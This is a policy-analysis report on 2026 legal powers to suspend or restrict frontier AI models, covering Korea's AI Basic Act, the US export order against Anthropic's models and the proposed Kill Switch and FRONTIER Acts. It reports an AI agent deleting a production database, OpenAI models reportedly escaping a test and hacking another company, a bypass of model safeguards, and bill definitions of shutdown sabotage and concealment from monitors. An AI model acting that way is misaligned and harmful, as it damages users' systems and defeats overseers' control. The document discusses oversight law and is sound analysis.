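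Enforcement starts with a fact-finding investigation. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Minister of Science and ICT can open one after learning of an actual or suspected violation of the transparency and safety duties, or receiving a report or complaint. Under Article 40, the ministry can then order the company to correct or stop the violation. Unlike an American attorney general, it doesn't have to ask a court first.

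It is less clear when the ministry could take a whole service offline. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a power to suspend a service that threatens safety, while Park ties the orders to non-compliance with the act. If Park is right, danger alone wouldn't justify a suspension. The difference may be small for a frontier model, because a developer that left a serious risk untreated would probably breach Article 32. The ministry could then argue that the only way to stop the violation was to suspend the service until the developer reduced the risk.

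The act's penalties for refusing an order are weak. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), less than New York would fine a company for going three weeks without a disclosure statement. The act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. A foreign company fined for ignoring an order may have to appoint a representative in Korea, which would give the ministry a local contact but no way to turn off the model. A large American developer that complied would probably do so to protect its business and reputation in Korea, since the fine would cost it almost nothing.

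The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports exceptions for deaths, human rights violations and national damage. Corrective orders follow an investigation, so the grace period should delay most of them too. If a test shows that a model is dangerous but no one has been harmed, the ministry would normally not open a case during this period, although the duty in Article 32 is meant to prevent harm.

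Much of the pressure for leniency came from smaller firms. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation, perhaps prompted by a complaint about a missing label, could cripple a start-up. This concern is reasonable for a law that covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, but it is a weak reason to delay investigations of the few companies that train models above 10^26 operations. The act may change soon. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reported that the ministry has begun an early review, and a presidential council has called for amendments.

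### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of the American laws argue that governments need information before they can regulate well. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Mandatory reports would let outsiders compare companies and alert officials to dangerous capabilities. A detailed technical standard could also become outdated within a year, while a company can revise its own framework quickly.

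Disclosure is also easier to enact. Anthropic supported SB 53, and three of its industry critics, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked for amendments rather than opposing it outright. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois largely followed it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Some federal bills would override the state laws.

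Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against copying California's law at the federal level. The advocacy group preferred the RAISE Act, which then still contained the deployment ban, because it offered "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce safety standards, whereas under SB 53 a state department can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature.

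The critics are right about one important case. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives beginners usable help with a dangerous virus. The developer publishes an accurate summary of the results and releases the model with weak safeguards, which its vaguely worded framework allows. It would have complied with all three state laws, but under the first version of the RAISE Act, the New York Attorney General could have gone to court immediately.

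The supporters' argument justifies starting with disclosure when officials don't yet know what to require, but it doesn't justify leaving a state unable to act when it learns of a serious danger. Legislators could have granted a narrow power to seek an injunction without writing technical standards. Disclosure can lead to a restriction if the information reaches someone with the authority to impose one. California's Office of Emergency Services can forward an incident report to the federal government, but this would stop a model only if a federal official had the power to stop it.

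## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 two frontier models went offline because of a US Commerce Department order issued under export-control law rather than an AI statute. Export-control law exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

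### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

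Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government access to models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm and disables both models within hours |
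| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff negotiate at the Commerce Department |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House send Lutnick 12 questions |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
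| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because Commerce could name the organisations that would use it. Lutnick listed them in an annex to his letter of 26 June and wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

Before releasing Fable 5 again, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The legal conditions went beyond this fix. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government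 on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How a restriction became a shutdown

The order's text restricted who could use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order's main sentence, which required a licence "until further notice" for exports to any destination or access by any "foreign person", wherever located. US citizens and permanent residents in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so in practice the order suspended the whole service. Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI also suspended a whole service, though its legal purpose was narrower.

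Another developer that received such a letter could keep serving Americans if it had already verified its customers' nationality. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have done the same for some business customers.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. It did not otherwise restrict internal use, and it did not stop Anthropic from training models. Officials would probably have to use this power before an open model is released, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

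### The legal authority and the required finding

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends these letters privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

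Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It provides for controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including "interim controls" that Commerce can impose by informing a single company. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

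The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which requires a finding of "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. In the text published by BIS, military intelligence means the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of those countries' armed forces. The finding therefore concerns who might obtain a model and for what purpose, and could not be made merely because a criminal gang used Fable 5 to attack hospitals or Anthropic lost control of the model.

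Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. A risk from Russian military intelligence seems a weak reason to require a licence for a civilian in Canada. The government could reply that an intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name.

Section 4817 also has a procedural condition that Commerce may not have met. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may control technology "identified" through an interagency process that includes a notice and comment period. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense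 and Energy departments review. This difference may explain why those departments didn't have to approve the letter, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's models were identified through the section 4817 process.

### Whether using a model is an export

Sending a model's weights abroad fits export law well. So does giving them to a foreign employee, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a chatbot's users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but not ordinary users.

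To reach those users, Commerce had to treat remote access as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, provided the supplier didn't hand over technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so the government could reply that a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon qualify. That argument would support a control on dangerous answers, but most answers have nothing to do with weapons. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

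The other reply is that foreign companies can train their own models on a model's answers, which transfers some of its abilities without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. Skilled engineers can sometimes do that, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS also wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. The definition of an export is probably the weakest part of the government's legal case.

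Another possible limit is that the 2018 Act bars Commerce from controlling items protected by an emergency-powers statute, whose protections extend to "informational materials". Section 4813(b) in the U.S. Code (2018) applies this limit to the export regulations, although the Harvard essay treats it as absent from them. A court could still decide that a model's answers are not informational materials.

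### Notice, hearing and review

Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but didn't give the facts behind it.

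The licence process was unlikely to help Anthropic, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial" and the company couldn't realistically have applied for individual licences covering a service with hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic defied the order. The 2018 Act allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully violate it. These penalties put much stronger pressure on a company to obey than the EU AI Act, under which it may refuse a withdrawal request and risk a fine.

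Court review is also narrower than usual. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. But it generally can't ask a judge to overturn the order merely because the evidence was thin or the reasoning poor, which were Anthropic's main complaints.

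Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Legion used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

Four House members asked for the missing explanation in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked which tests supported the finding, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and another, Ted Lieu, is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

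### The arguments for and against the order

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, writing that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed Anthropic's response to the reported vulnerabilities. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

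Officials had a good reason to act quickly. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. On the evening of 12 June, officials may not have known how much more the technique could unlock. A suspension of a few days to find out would have been defensible.

The evidence for a longer restriction looks weak. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the government published nothing to contradict them. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it doesn't explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. More than 80 cybersecurity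 executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive. According to a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the military-intelligence finding better than Amazon's report does, and would explain why the order included Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

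Critics also worried about the precedent. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objected that the government then disabled the model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Companies have less reason to volunteer for a government review if passing one offers so little protection.

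Others suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves a political motive, but Commerce made the suspicion harder to dispel by keeping its evidence private.

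Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Voluntary requests and the consequences of refusal

The 2 June executive order had set up a less coercive process, in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing, so companies can legally decline to take part.

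After the Anthropic order, refusing to come forward looked riskier for laboratories. When a congressman asked what would make the next one come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat would be much less credible if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent the use of export controls for this purpose.

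On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, at the government's request. The request carried no penalty for refusal, but by then Anthropic's public model had been offline for two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal.

After the order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. No statute required these promises, but they were not entirely voluntary. Cooperation was one of Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls, and the licence requirement could return if Anthropic broke its promises.

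The government's accord with AI companies in late September was also voluntary. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to join, so they faced no penalty just for staying out.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Such a request has no legal force by itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they would restrict access to their findings but did not announce a pause. The Commerce Department might be able to require a licence before they shared unpublished results with foreign colleagues, but it has no obvious way under export law to stop American researchers from continuing the work in the United States.

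## The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It would create a power specifically for AI, unlike the law used for the export order on Anthropic's models, which was written for other purposes.

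The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The sponsors later cited that incident as a reason to pass the bill.

### Which companies and systems it covers

The text before the US House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it meets three conditions:

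- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one;
- it makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It could cover a software firm that earns enough from a coding assistant built on another company's model, although that firm might be able to switch off only its own assistant.

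The conditions on availability and revenue refer to "such technology", which could mean one system or all of a company's covered systems. Suppose a company with $10 billion in AI revenue releases a new model in January. If the conditions apply to each system separately, the company would have no duties for the new model until the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. The company might have replaced it by then. If the conditions apply to all its systems together, the bill would cover the new model immediately.

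The second reading would probably also cover a model that the company uses only internally, because the definition of a covered system depends on the cost of computing and doesn't mention release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties. The Secretary could settle the matter by rule, since the bill requires both definitions to be updated within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

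Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a downloaded model however they like, but he didn't rule out covering them later. The bill lets the Secretary consider, when updating the definitions, how a company makes its weights available. A company that published its weights but also sold access through its own servers could already meet the conditions for the service it sells.

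### The duty to be able to shut down

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. They would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky;
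- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or specify how it differs from stopping inference. It can't mean destroying the weights, at least in an emergency, because a company that receives an order must preserve them. The power to identify risky accounts covers the risk of an ordinary violation of law or of the company's terms of service, as well as the risk of an incident.

In writing the rules, CISA must consider a "graduated" set of measures matched to how severe and immediate a risk is:

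- slowing the system down, by limiting its speed, its users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do. But the bill requires CISA only to consider the graduated approach, so the final rules could leave it out.

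SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a shutdown capability before training a model. The Kill Switch bill imposes the duty later, once a company earns substantial revenue from the technology.

### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
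- conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Unintended conduct is the only ground for intervention that requires harm. If a company found that a deployed model had been hiding its actions from a monitor, for example, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

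Loss of control is the broadest category. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, undermines a shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition doesn't require risk, and the examples don't limit it, although *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the category as a risky action that the developer didn't intend.

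In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsor describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to "fix" a credential mismatch. If a covered system did that to a customer, officials could plausibly call it a loss of control. Shutting down the whole model would be much harder to justify, because an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

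Deliberate misuse fits the definition less well. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, the chatbot is pursuing a user's goal, and the bill distinguishes users from operators. Officials could argue that neither the developer nor the operator intended that goal. A company could answer that "loss of control" refers to a system acting against human instructions, whereas the chatbot followed the criminal's instructions.

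### Why a known danger isn't enough

CISA's graduated measures would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. The Secretary could give orders only once an incident "has occurred". CISA could therefore require a company to be able to restrict a risky model, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power to make the company restrict it before an incident occurred.

If a developer's tests showed that its public model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the department could subpoena the test results and investigate, but the danger alone wouldn't be a covered incident. An attempt by the model to disable its monitoring during those tests wouldn't be one either, because the bill excludes incidents that occur in red-teaming or other structured testing.

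This exclusion is reasonable because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour so that developers can fix it, and companies would test less if each bad result could lead to a shutdown. But the bill doesn't distinguish between a model that misbehaves inside a controlled test and one that gets out of the test and damages someone else's computers. An amendment could keep the exclusion for ordinary test results and remove it once the effects spread outside the test.

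The sponsors' descriptions of the bill are broader than its text. Lieu wrote that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both OpenAI's incident and the weak safeguards that led to the export order. But weak safeguards aren't one of the four incidents, and the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's protections were probably doing structured testing. If the bill had been law in June, Homeland Security probably couldn't have acted on their report, and an administration that wanted to restrict the model would still have needed export controls.

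### From order to appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto it. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It must carry out the order and then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records of its operation), notify operators and users of the order and its likely effect on them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

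| Step | Deadline | If the order came at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | Noon on Wednesday 3 March |
| Secretary decides; silence counts as refusal | Five days after the request | Monday 8 March, if the company used its full 48 hours |
| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 60 days after the order | Friday 30 April |

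A request for reconsideration doesn't pause the order. In the example, the model could be offline for a week before the company learned the result, and the Secretary could reject the request by doing nothing. The company would then have only the written reasons for the original order to challenge.

A company could petition the court on the first day, because the bill doesn't require it to ask for reconsideration first. The bill doesn't mention a pause during court review, but federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case. To get a suspension, the company would normally have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If the court took the case, the company could probably challenge thin evidence or poor reasoning, because the bill doesn't exempt these decisions from ordinary administrative law. Anthropic generally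 couldn't bring such challenges under export law.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company that repaired its model after four months would be past both deadlines for challenging the order. It could ask the Secretary to end the order, and might be able to sue under general administrative law if the Secretary unreasonably refused, but the bill gives it no procedure for having the order lifted. Congress would receive a report on the incident and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for it. If orders expired automatically after 30 days unless renewed on new findings, officials would have to justify keeping a repaired model offline.

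The bill doesn't expressly let the Secretary stop a training run. An order "may include" the four actions that companies must be able to take, which doesn't rule out other actions, so officials could try to add a halt to training. Lieu told CNBC that the bill doesn't slow down how companies build their models, which would count against that reading. An order to stop inference could still interrupt much post-training, which requires running the model.

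### Penalties and the 30-day exception

A company that violated the act would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. The higher maximum would also apply to failing to preserve the weights or notify users. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider the gravity of the violation, any earlier violations and the company's efforts to comply.

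A company that ignored a shutdown order for 60 days could owe $1.2 billion. If the company earned $500 million a year from the technology, the maximum daily penalty would be about 15 times its average daily revenue from it. If it earned $50 billion, the penalty would be about a seventh of that daily revenue, so the company might lose less by paying than by going offline. The department would then probably need the Attorney General to seek a court order, which the bill allows even before a violation.

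The bill's exception for technical defects could seriously weaken the duty. A "technical defect" isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a fault found during a routine drill, but if a software bug caused a shutdown mechanism to fail during an actual emergency, the company could argue that it still had 30 days to fix it. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to faults found outside an emergency.

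### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that companies can turn off their most powerful systems. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard" in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI also support it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The sponsors' description of the poll gives no figure for support for the government's power to order a shutdown.

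Lieu's second argument is that officials had to improvise in June with a trade law that gave them no risk thresholds and no graduated options. His bill would improve on that law by naming the incidents, requiring proportionality and providing a route to court. He promises that officials would "restrict first" and shut a model down only when nothing less would work. The bill doesn't require them to try a restriction first, though a company could argue that a shutdown was disproportionate if a restriction would have been enough.

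Lieu also compares the power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. That comparison supports a stronger bill, because regulators can order a car recalled over a safety defect before it kills anyone. Under his bill, a comparable defect in a model, such as a filter that users can easily bypass, would have to lead to a covered incident before the power could be used.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article by Luke O'Grady, calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor that attackers would try to use. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. O'Grady concedes that the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch endangers a system's availability. He worries about banks, power grids and water systems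 that come to depend on AI agents.

The backdoor comparison is weak for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can already turn them off. In June, Anthropic disabled two models within hours without a legally required kill switch. The bill leaves the controls with the company and gives the government no direct access. But a single mechanism that could stop a model everywhere would be an attractive target for a hacker or a disgruntled employee, so CISA's rules would need to protect it, for example by requiring two people to approve its use.

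The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. An order to the developer would then achieve little unless someone could still cut the power. Unlike SB 1047, the Kill Switch bill requires cloud companies to be able to cut the power only if they meet the bill's conditions themselves.

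The two sides also disagree about how customers would react to the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win business from those that can't. O'Grady asks why a foreign government would buy an American agent that its maker must be able to switch off remotely. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Both arguments have some force. A hospital in Ohio may want its supplier to have an off switch, and a ministry in Paris may worry about who can order the supplier to use it. Rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the ministry's concern, because the June order cut off foreign users under existing law.

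In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. The Lieu-Moran bill names who decides, but the other two concerns apply to it more directly because it does not define "shut down" and its loss-of-control category can cover anything from a minor agent error to an escape.

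### The bill's prospects

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and that he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had failed in September to get the unanimous consent it needed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

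The Kill Switch bill would leave state AI laws in force, but would exempt companies' confidential reports to Homeland Security from state public-records laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace weaker state ones, but opposes using them to block stricter ones. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. From that date, Democrats will control the House, and Lieu will be among the leaders who set its agenda.

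## The FRONTIER Act's emergency and corrective orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, the same day as the Kill Switch bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model before the model had hurt anyone. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. Congress has not passed the bill.

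### What changed between June and July

Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered far more than frontier models, including AI lessons in schools, employment forecasts and liquid cooling. Legislators circulate discussion drafts, which have no bill number or legal force, mainly to collect objections.

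For frontier models, the draft relied on published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. The government could have enforced these duties with civil penalties and injunctions, but the draft contained no emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems. The center's guidelines and standards would have been voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

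In the weeks that followed, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape in the announcement of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as part of the broader framework in the June draft, but the bill's text differs from the draft in several important ways.

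| Point | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Also cyber |
| Scale of harm | No requirement that it come from one incident | Must come from a single incident |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | A critical safety incident | Not an incident by itself |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
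| Protection of whistleblowers | A section against retaliation | None |
| Preemption of state laws | Three years | No expiry date; limited to three subjects |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the shorter reporting deadline. But the bill also shortened the list of what developers must report. If outsiders found a way past a model's filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, that could have counted under the draft as a failure of the model's "risk-mitigation measures". Under the bill, the developer would have to report it only if it led to something on the list, such as loss of control.

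Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could still report a critical safety incident through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to any member of the public, but the bill does not protect them from being fired for doing so.

### What the Secretary must find

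Section 8 of the text before the US House of Representatives requires a finding that the development, deployment or internal use of a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. Both set thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and both cover harm that a model causes by helping with a weapon, carrying out attacks or crimes unsupervised, or evading control.

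The bill excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information that people can find in a similar form from sources other than AI models. A company therefore couldn't defend a chatbot's weapons advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close even if the disaster is not. Suppose tests show that a public model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. An attack might take a year to prepare, and perhaps nobody has started, but the risk of one is already present, so the bill, read literally, would let the Secretary act. The developer would argue that every existing risk is present, so this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. A judge might well require some sign of urgency. Even so, the power is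 broader than the Kill Switch bill's, under which the same test result would not justify an order.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons, and must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who could not veto the order. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

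### The contents and reach of an order

An order may cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could close a model to the public but leave it open to vetted hospitals, allow access through a programming interface but forbid publication of the weights, or permit the service only while a particular filter is running. Each order must state:

- the developer and the model or models;
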